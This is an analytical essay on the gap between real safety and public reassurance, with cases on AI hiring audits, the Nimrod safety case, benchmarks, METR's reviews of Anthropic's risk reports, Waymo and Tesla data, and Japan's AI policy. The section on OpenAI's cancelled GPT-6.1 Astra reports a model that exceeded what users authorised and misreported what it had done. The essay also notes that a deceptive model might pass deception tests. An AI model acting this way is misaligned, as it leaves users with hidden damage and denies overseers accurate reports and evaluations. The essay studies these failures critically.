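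A job applicant can therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of a report. A published report is not much more informative, because employers choose whether to publish one, and an employer that gets an embarrassing result has a strong incentive to reconsider whether the law applies to it.

The city's enforcement had a similar weakness. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible department in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews. The department had checked these companies, but its findings hardly depended on whether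 they complied.

The comptroller's audit did better, since it found problems and the city responded. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. If it does, more employers will publish audits, but that alone won't make their software fairer, because the law still doesn't require anyone to act on a bad ratio.

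### A safety case for an aircraft assumed to be safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In principle it is better than a checklist for making a system safe, because writing one requires identifying the ways the system could kill people and explaining why each is unlikely enough. The standard example of a safety case that went wrong is the one for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft.

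On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades, and a safety case finished the year before the fire had failed to deal with it.

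The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ supported the work without properly reading the reports. The ministry's own team then did a poor job of rating the remaining hazards.

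The aircraft was unsafe, yet its safety case concluded that it was safe. The process had most of what a modern assurance scheme would require, including a list of hazards, a risk rating for each, an outside adviser and formal approval, but none of these changed the conclusion. Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident, so this one not only wasted money but also used up the best opportunity to find the fault. It also left officials more confident that there was none.

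Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, having the aircraft's operators do more of the work themselves, and calling them "risk cases". The new name would at least discourage authors from starting with the conclusion that the system is safe. An organisation could go further and pay a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous, then require the authors to respond before anyone approves it.

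### Benchmarks that track general capability

AI developers often support claims of safety with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that tests of general ability do not. They collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used a statistical method related to factor analysis to combine them into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark correlated with their capability scores.

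Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. The correlation was above 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could therefore improve its "safety" scores simply by building a larger model. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge. The correlation between capability and safety on that test was about −0.9. Other benchmarks, including some for social bias, were much less closely related to capability.

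A safety benchmark can be meaningful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A more capable chatbot will probably get fewer drug doses wrong, which makes it safer for patients. But a model can be dangerous because it deceives its users or helps criminals, and greater ability makes those problems worse. Tests of moral judgement mostly show whether a model can work out the answer people want. A model that knew the right answer but acted otherwise would get the same score as one that acted on it.

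Benchmarks also stop measuring further gains in ability once every new model scores almost perfectly, which researchers call saturation. By August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had this problem with its best task-based tests of how well AI could do AI research, according to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once a test is saturated, evaluators have to rely on harder tasks or on other evidence, such as how quickly the developer's research is progressing.

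### Human oversight as reassurance

Many laws and policies try to make AI acceptable by requiring a person to supervise it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies for government algorithms. His first objection was that research suggests people cannot do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and often cannot tell which is which. His second was that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, since officials and vendors can say that a human makes the final decision and can blame that human if something goes wrong.

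Adding a human supervisor can increase the number of mistakes. If software gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong, and the supervisor corrects 3 of those but wrongly overrules 5 of the 90 correct ones, 12 of the final decisions are wrong. Oversight reduces errors only if the supervisor corrects more mistakes than they introduce. In Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment, even the most successful group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

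Green's first objection does not apply everywhere. Supervisors may oversee software well if they have time, expertise and information that the software lacks. For example, a nurse who can see that a patient is limping may notice at once that a record is wrong. Green's proposal allows for such cases. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment.

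An agency could gather such evidence fairly easily by mixing cases with known errors into a supervisor's ordinary work and counting how many the supervisor catches. Airports already test security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. If supervisors approve the planted errors about as often as correct decisions, their approval provides only procedural safety.

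The second objection is harder to test because it concerns what governments would have done otherwise. An agency that could not promise human oversight might have abandoned the algorithm, or it might have used it without oversight. New York's law at least illustrates the mechanism, because an employer doesn't need an audit if its recruiters have a large enough say over the software's recommendations, whether or not they notice its mistakes.

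### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some AI developers now publish documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses four kinds of threat in 186 pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that none of the ratings was above "low", but that two were worse than before. One was for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The Nimrod's safety case contained no comparable disclosure. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about such ratings, because the company's confidence in its filters was partly misplaced during those months.

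Another section of the report covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research itself. Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly but did not yet think it had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Doubling mattered because a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

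METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was allowed to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. Anthropic's central private estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but it made the acceleration sound smaller and the threshold further away than Anthropic's own figures did.

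METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR therefore did not prove the August statement wrong, but it did correct the impression that Anthropic was safely below the threshold.

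#### How independent the reviews were

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees, and METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the caveats that METR disclosed. METR used Anthropic's models for free during the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's contribution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. Financial auditors have a similar problem because they depend on their clients for fees.

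The largest limitation was secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. Anthropic may well be right, and publishing the evidence could even add to the danger METR was studying. METR did at least have the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, and it used that right.

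METR had less to work with in other reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers can't know whether they are seeing every review or only those Anthropic found acceptable. METR (2026) could test Claude Mythos 5.2 directly for its evaluation of the model, but Anthropic had an opportunity to edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

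Reviewers can find a bad argument by reading a developer's documents, even if they can't tell what the documents leave out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February report, questioned the use of a staff survey and objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research well before it could automate all of it. By November, METR thought this was happening.

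METR clearly could have published different conclusions, since it disagreed with Anthropic on a point that mattered. It is less clear that its conclusions changed what Anthropic did. In the week METR published, Anthropic had already written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones. Anthropic might have said the same without METR, although it knew throughout the autumn that outsiders had seen its figures.

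### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that an evaluation can change what reaches the public. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to a quotation in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

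Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI scrapped the launch because Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Both faults matter more as models work for longer without supervision. If an agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, the user may not discover the damage until much later.

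These tests gave different results for a better and a worse model, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of the difference. New York's audits do not lead to such action, and the Nimrod's safety case neither distinguished a better aircraft from a worse one nor led to action. But OpenAI wrote the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result itself, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a model would have to be to fail. And a model that deceives skilfully enough might pass tests of deception.

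Repeated testing can also weaken a good test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If a developer keeps adjusting the model without making it safer, and tests it five times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. OpenAI's release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November is reassuring to the extent that the company fixed the faults rather than just raising the scores. Evaluators can check this by keeping some tests secret from the people who train the model and using each of those tests only once.

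The cancellation protected users from a model with known faults, but it also led to headlines about a deceptive AI. A developer that had not run the two evaluations could have released the same model in October without alarming anyone.

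## Automated driving: measured safety and public confidence

We can't say how much fear of GPT-6.1 Astra was justified, because nobody knows how many people it would have harmed if OpenAI had released it. Public confidence in automated driving is easier to compare with measured safety, because police and regulators record crashes, analysts can divide them by the miles driven, and pollsters have asked people about self-driving cars for at least a decade. The comparison shows that many people fear driverless taxis that have a good record on city streets, and that some drivers expect too much of systems that need constant supervision.

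Engineers divide automated driving systems into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within a limited area. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

### Waymo's record on city streets

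Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes a comparison between its cars' crashes and those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
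| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the car.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts adjust the human rate by giving more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most and by allowing for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink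 from 82% to 74%. The advantage varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result of such an analysis, but its researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can repeat the calculation from public data. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious Waymo crashes in 2025. The one it considered most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

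The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three over the total distance Waymo has covered.

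Even a safer car can add to total harm if it creates extra traffic. A Waymo mile produces about 18% as many injury crashes as an ordinary one, so the service prevents injuries if more than about 18% of its miles replace ordinary driving. It could add to injuries if nearly all its passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but the right test is what share of its miles replace ordinary driving.

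### Most people would rather not ride

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Another 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. In YouGov's November 2026 study, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy.

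Public distrust of driverless cars seems to persist even where they operate. Waymo has driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles, but most of the county's residents doubt that such services are safe, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 5% of the 1,280 people surveyed had recently used one.

Public confidence has not risen steadily as the safety record has grown. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis over those six years. More recently, the share of Americans enthusiastic about driverless cars rose from 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32% in *Driverless Cars* (2026).

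This unease is largely unwarranted for someone choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver for a five-mile trip across a city. The chance of a crash that injures somebody is about 3 in a million with Waymo and 19 in a million with the human driver. But the pollsters asked about driverless cars in general, and Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe its competitors are. Cruise, once its main rival, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road.

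People can also feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars for reasons other than crashes. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons fear job losses most. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable about the cars but tend to believe the technology will one day be as safe as human drivers, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*. Better crash figures would do little to reassure someone who is worried about taxi drivers' incomes.

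#### Does a ride change people's minds?

In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The TBD National Center, which surveyed 8,567 Americans, found that people who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone. Both surveys compared different people at a single time. People who already liked the idea were probably the first to try it, so the ride itself may account for only part of the gap.

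Measuring the same people twice avoids this problem. In a Chinese field experiment published by Zhigang Xu and colleagues in 2018, 300 students rated an automated car before and after riding in it, and their trust rose.

An uneventful ride can reassure passengers, but it gives them almost no evidence about rare crashes. A five-mile trip would end without an injury crash more than 99.99% of the time whether Waymo or an average human was driving, and even a car ten times as dangerous as the human driver would do so about 99.98% of the time. Passengers can learn whether a car brakes smoothly or gives cyclists enough room, which may be a clue to its safety.

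### What a crash average leaves out

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", citing repeated incursions into zones where people were working. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too.

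The 82% figure can't show whether the regulator overreacted, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Even if it included them, it would not have counted these incidents, since nobody was hurt. A dangerous fault affects the injury crash rate only after it injures someone, and even then the effect is small. One more injury crash would raise Waymo's rate from 0.670 to 0.674 per million miles, even if the victim were a road worker and the same fault threatened every road crew in the state.

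The cars also share their software. When a human driver misreads a road closure, the next driver may well get it right, but three Waymos made the same mistake at the same site. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles that month. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other, people directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already updated the software for hand signals but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

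CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier attempt to deal with closures, a recall issued after cars had driven past signs closing the ramps. There is similar doubt about Waymo's fix for school buses. The company changed its software in late 2025 to keep its cars from passing buses that had stopped with red lights flashing, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after that change, and NHTSA is investigating whether the fix failed. People deciding whether to trust a company have good reason to care whether it can repair a fault once it knows about it, and a low crash rate doesn't show that.

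The risk also falls on pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, neither choose the ride nor benefit from it. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, instead of about 65. The taxis therefore don't seem to protect their passengers by endangering other people. But the figures don't separately count road crews, police officers directing traffic or children getting off a bus, the people these faults endanger.

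If Waymo is as much safer than people on freeways as it is on city streets, the freeway ban will still cause some injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison, so for now the regulator has to weigh a known fault against an unmeasured safety benefit.

### Driver assistance that people overestimate

Reassurance is more dangerous in a Level 2 system such as Autopilot than in a driverless car, because the driver has to watch for the system's mistakes. A Waymo passenger's nervousness doesn't make the ride less safe, but an Autopilot user who feels relaxed enough to look at a phone leaves the system without its only backup.

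The names of these systems may encourage that mistake. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision. In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without naming their makers. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other names, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names.

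Many of these drivers had probably heard of Autopilot already, so the survey can't separate the effect of the word from that of Tesla's reputation. An AAA Foundation experiment published in 2020 avoided this problem by using invented names. In it, 90 people learned to use the same car, but one group was told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and the other "DriveAssist". In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group also tended to overestimate what the system could do. However, their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the other group's had stressed its limits, so the experiment shows the effect of the whole marketing message, not just the name.

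Neither study measured crashes. NHTSA came closer in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part, and it concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could deliver. The agency thought the name might contribute to the problem, but it could not determine how many of the crashes would have happened under a different name. It also blamed Tesla's weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

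California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and an administrative judge agreed. In December 2025 the department adopted the ruling but postponed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars, to give the company time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the department dropped the suspension and announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state.

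The new wording is more accurate and may help people choose a car, but it may not make drivers watch the road. Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot lowered people's trust in it without clearly reducing its influence on them. Drivers could similarly accept that a system needs supervision and still let their attention drift after an uneventful hour. A camera that checks where the driver is looking addresses that inattention directly.

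The AAA Foundation found that between 2019 and 2025, drivers came to see Level 2 driver-assistance systems as safer, trusted them more and increasingly preferred them, while their comfort with robotaxis fell. Yet robotaxis have the stronger safety record, and the Insurance Institute reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. Some of the trust in driver assistance may still be sensible. Drivers may mean that they trust themselves to supervise it, or they may be thinking of automatic emergency braking, which often comes in the same cars and roughly halves crashes into the car ahead.

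### Safety as "a matter of course"

In its 2020 report, the Science Council of Japan reasoned that automated driving is meant to prevent the crashes that human error causes, so its safety is "a matter of course" (*atarimae*). The council saw the remaining task as making people feel secure enough to accept it, as they had long accepted automation in trains and aircraft. It considered how the driver of a Level 3 car could comfortably hand over control, how passengers would feel on a driverless bus, and how motorists would feel beside a convoy of lorries with a driver only in the first.

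In 2020 the council's statement described an aim, since no company's cars had driven enough miles without a driver to measure how safe they were. The evidence now supports the statement for one company's taxis on the streets of five American urban areas, where fear does seem to be a larger obstacle than danger. The evidence does not yet support it for freeways or for other companies.

At Level 2 the assumption is harmful, because a manufacturer that took safety for granted and worked on its customers' peace of mind would be encouraging them to stop supervising a system that needs supervision. At Level 3, drivers have to trust the system enough to stop driving but stay alert enough to take over, and the council recognised that this handover was a problem for designers. Making drivers feel more secure would help them trust the system but could easily make them less alert.

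The council also treated some problems as matters of peace of mind that later proved to be matters of safety, such as how pedestrians would communicate with a car that has no driver to make eye contact with. Six years later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet partly because its cars could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand.

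## Whether reassurance should be a goal of AI policy

Japan's AI policy pursues peace of mind alongside safety. Unlike the Science Council's treatment of automated driving, it doesn't take safety for granted. The government hopes that people will use AI more if they are less anxious about it. The case for pursuing reassurance depends on whether unease is itself a harm, whether it keeps people from using useful systems, and how much weight public judgement deserves in a democracy.

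### Japan's AI law and Basic Plan

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office explained the law by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were anxious about it. The law created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan. It also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and guide and advise companies. Companies must cooperate, but the law sets no fines.

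The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025, with "trustworthy AI" as its theme. Tanabe (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, compared this idea with the OECD's AI principles and found a strong emphasis on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety.

But the Japanese government also cared about how people felt. In the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), it blamed Japan's slow adoption of AI partly on people's "insufficient understanding of its effects and risks". It accepted that risks such as false outputs, discrimination, crime and cyberattacks "understandably cause public anxiety". To encourage people to try AI, it proposed to "dispel public anxiety" by identifying risks promptly and ensuring transparency, fairness and safety.

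Under the plan, safer AI is therefore meant to reassure people, and that reassurance is meant to lead to wider use. This order is sensible, but the plan gives no guidance for when the goals conflict, such as when publishing failures might frighten users.

The Cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026, and the government intends to revise it every year for now. The new plan describes the risks as more complex and serious, particularly because AI agents can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Its main passages on risk no longer mention dispelling anxiety. Under an earlier draft, ministries were to consider the "social acceptance" of AI when protecting young people, but the final text refers to technical progress instead. These changes may reflect a shift towards reducing risk, although the plan still pairs *anzen* (safety) with *anshin* (peace of mind).

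#### How *anshin* became "secure"

English readers could easily miss that pairing. The first plan's official translation promises "safe, secure and 'Trustworthy AI'". In the Japanese draft that went to ministers, the first two words are *anzen* and *anshin*, so "secure" refers to peace of mind. Most English readers would probably take it to mean protected against hackers, but the Japanese texts use another word, *sekyuriti*, for that.

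The second plan's translators used "safety and security" for both pairs. The phrase means *anzen* and *anshin* in a passage on policies for controlling AI, but safety and *sekyuriti* in a passage on guidelines for AI developers and users. The first plan's translators used "reassurance" once, where the Japanese refers to the safety of infrastructure and *anshin* in daily life.

The Hiroshima AI Process has the same ambiguity. Japan started this international effort on AI governance in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Its stated aim in English is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Its code of conduct calls on developers to protect their systems against theft and attack, so English readers have good reason to take "secure" in that sense. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) uses the phrase "safe, secure, and 'Trustworthy AI'" in its passage on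 the process, where the Japanese draft again has *anzen* and *anshin*. Japanese readers may therefore expect the process to give them peace of mind, which English readers may not see in the same promise.

A developer can test whether a system resists a known attack, but cannot guarantee that its users will feel at ease. The government's guidelines of December 2025 avoid this problem by leaving *anshin* (reassurance) out of their ten elements of appropriate AI, which include safety and *sekyuriti* (security).

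#### Which measures reduce risk

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in February 2024, is the government's main body for testing AI. The first plan called for roughly doubling its staff at once, with Britain's institute of about 200 people as a benchmark. The second gave it more work, including testing highly capable models for threats to national security and collecting reports of incidents. AISI does not license AI systems, so its tests reduce risk only if developers or ministries act on the results. In the second plan, the government promises a mechanism for incorporating the results into rules and ministries' practice.

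Most of the government's measures could affect both risk and confidence:

| Measure | How it could reduce harm | How it could affect confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of AI models | Developers repair the faults | People know that a public body has checked |
| Searches for weaknesses in government computer systems | Staff repair them before attackers find them | Little, unless the government publicises the work |
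| Advice for people harmed by AI | Victims can limit the damage | People know where to turn |
| A "try it first" campaign, with 180,000 officials using AI | Users may learn to spot typical errors | AI becomes familiar |
| An international AI summit in Japan | Governments may agree on better safeguards | The government hopes to increase public understanding |

The Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese national newspaper, thought the government was too keen to promote AI. Its October 2025 editorial, *Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?*, responded to an outline of the government's first AI plan. The outline acknowledged that many people felt uneasy about AI, but the newspaper found too few concrete measures to address the risks. It cited fraudulent investment advertisements with fake celebrities and sexual images made from photographs of children, and called for firm legal regulation.

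The plan adopted two months later included concrete measures, such as expanding AISI and supporting technology that identifies AI-generated material. But it still relied mainly on guidelines and voluntary action to govern the conduct of developers and companies. The criticism was therefore fair about legal regulation, but less fair about the plan as a whole.

The Yomiuri Shimbun also warned that a government that makes light of the risks won't win public understanding. That may be true, but playing down a serious risk would be wrong even if it worked.

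### Is unease a harm in itself?

People who lie awake worrying are suffering, whether or not the danger is real. It is difficult to say how much a government should spend to relieve them. Portney (1992) posed this question in *Trouble in Happyville*, using an imaginary town of 1,000 adults.

Happyville's drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident believes may be causing cancer. Ten of the world's best risk assessors have found no sign that it does, even at much higher doses. They admit that nobody could prove it harmless, but each would stake their reputation on its being harmless. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all officials and remain frightened. Each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have the substance removed.

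Portney asked readers whether the yearly benefit of removing the contaminant would be $1 million, nothing or something in between. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay, which gives $1 million. But the residents want to pay for protection from cancer, and the treatment would not prevent any cancers.

Relief from fear has some value, though probably much less than $1 million. Suppose a resident who knew the water was harmless, but couldn't stop worrying, would pay $100 a year to be rid of the worry. Suppose treatment costs $600,000 a year.

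| What the director counts | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| What residents are willing to pay | $1,000,000 | +$400,000 |
| Cancers prevented | $0 | −$600,000 |
| Relief from fear | $100,000 | −$500,000 |

Unease can therefore be a real harm without justifying the cost of treatment. If treatment cost only $50,000, relieving people's fear would be enough to justify it.

Suppose the director could build a fake treatment plant for $10,000, a sixtieth of the cost of a real one, and it would relieve the residents' fear just as well because they would never find out. If relief were all that mattered, the director should build the fake. Most people would presumably object, because the residents asked for clean water and the director would be deceiving them. So even when the water is harmless, a government has obligations that a survey of people's feelings would not measure.

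Portney also asked what should happen if a factory had put the substance in the water and the residents sued. Would someone who valued its removal at $1 million a year make the factory pay that much in damages? If so, the factory would have to pay for a danger that the best experts couldn't find. Damages based on fear alone would also reward anyone who made the residents more afraid.

### A town that ignores a real danger

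In the reverse of Happyville, the water does cause cancer, but the residents are sure it is clean and would pay nothing to treat it. If the benefit of treatment is measured by what they would pay, removing the poison counts as having no benefit.

Hardly anyone would accept that. But a director who treats the water in both towns is following the residents' beliefs in Happyville and the experts' findings in the other town. The director could defend this as caution, since wasting money is better than letting people die. That principle is reasonable, but it supports reducing possible harm, not reassuring people. The residents of the second town are already calm, and the director may have to frighten them to win their support for treating the water.

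Pauly, Kunreuther and Vaupel (1984), in *Public protection against misperceived risks*, discuss real cases in which people may underestimate the chance of a flood where they live, or how much devices such as airbags protect them. Experts may recommend making such protection compulsory, but politicians often ignore them or prefer to compensate victims afterwards. A government that judged its success by how calm people were would have little reason to do better, because people would not be complaining.

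AI policy has to deal with both kinds of mistake. Chatbot users who see no need to check an answer because it has citations are like the residents of the second town, while someone who avoids a driverless taxi that is safer than their own driving is more like the residents of Happyville. A general campaign to reduce anxiety about AI could help the person avoiding the taxi but make the chatbot users even less careful.

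### When people act on mistaken beliefs

Portney's residents feared the water, but he didn't say whether they stopped drinking it. Salanié and Treich (2009) found in *Regulation in Happyville* that how people act on their beliefs can change what the director should do.

They compare two directors who both want the residents to be as well off as possible. A *populist* director judges the residents' welfare by the residents' own beliefs and therefore invests in treatment. A *paternalistic* director judges it by the director's own beliefs and knows the water is harmless. This director may still invest in treatment, because the residents' reactions to the supposed danger can leave them worse off.

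Suppose each resident spends $300 a year on bottled water they don't need, and treating the tap water would cost $200 per resident.

| Yearly cost per resident | Bottled water | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Treatment, and everyone returns to tap water | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Treatment, and half return to tap water | $150 | $200 | $350 |

If everyone returns to tap water, treatment saves each resident a net $100, even though it removes no danger. If only half return, it loses an average of $50 per resident. The director should therefore invest if more than two thirds of the residents will return, unless there is a cheaper way to persuade them. The calculation leaves out peace of mind, so the argument holds even for someone who thinks governments should ignore people's feelings.

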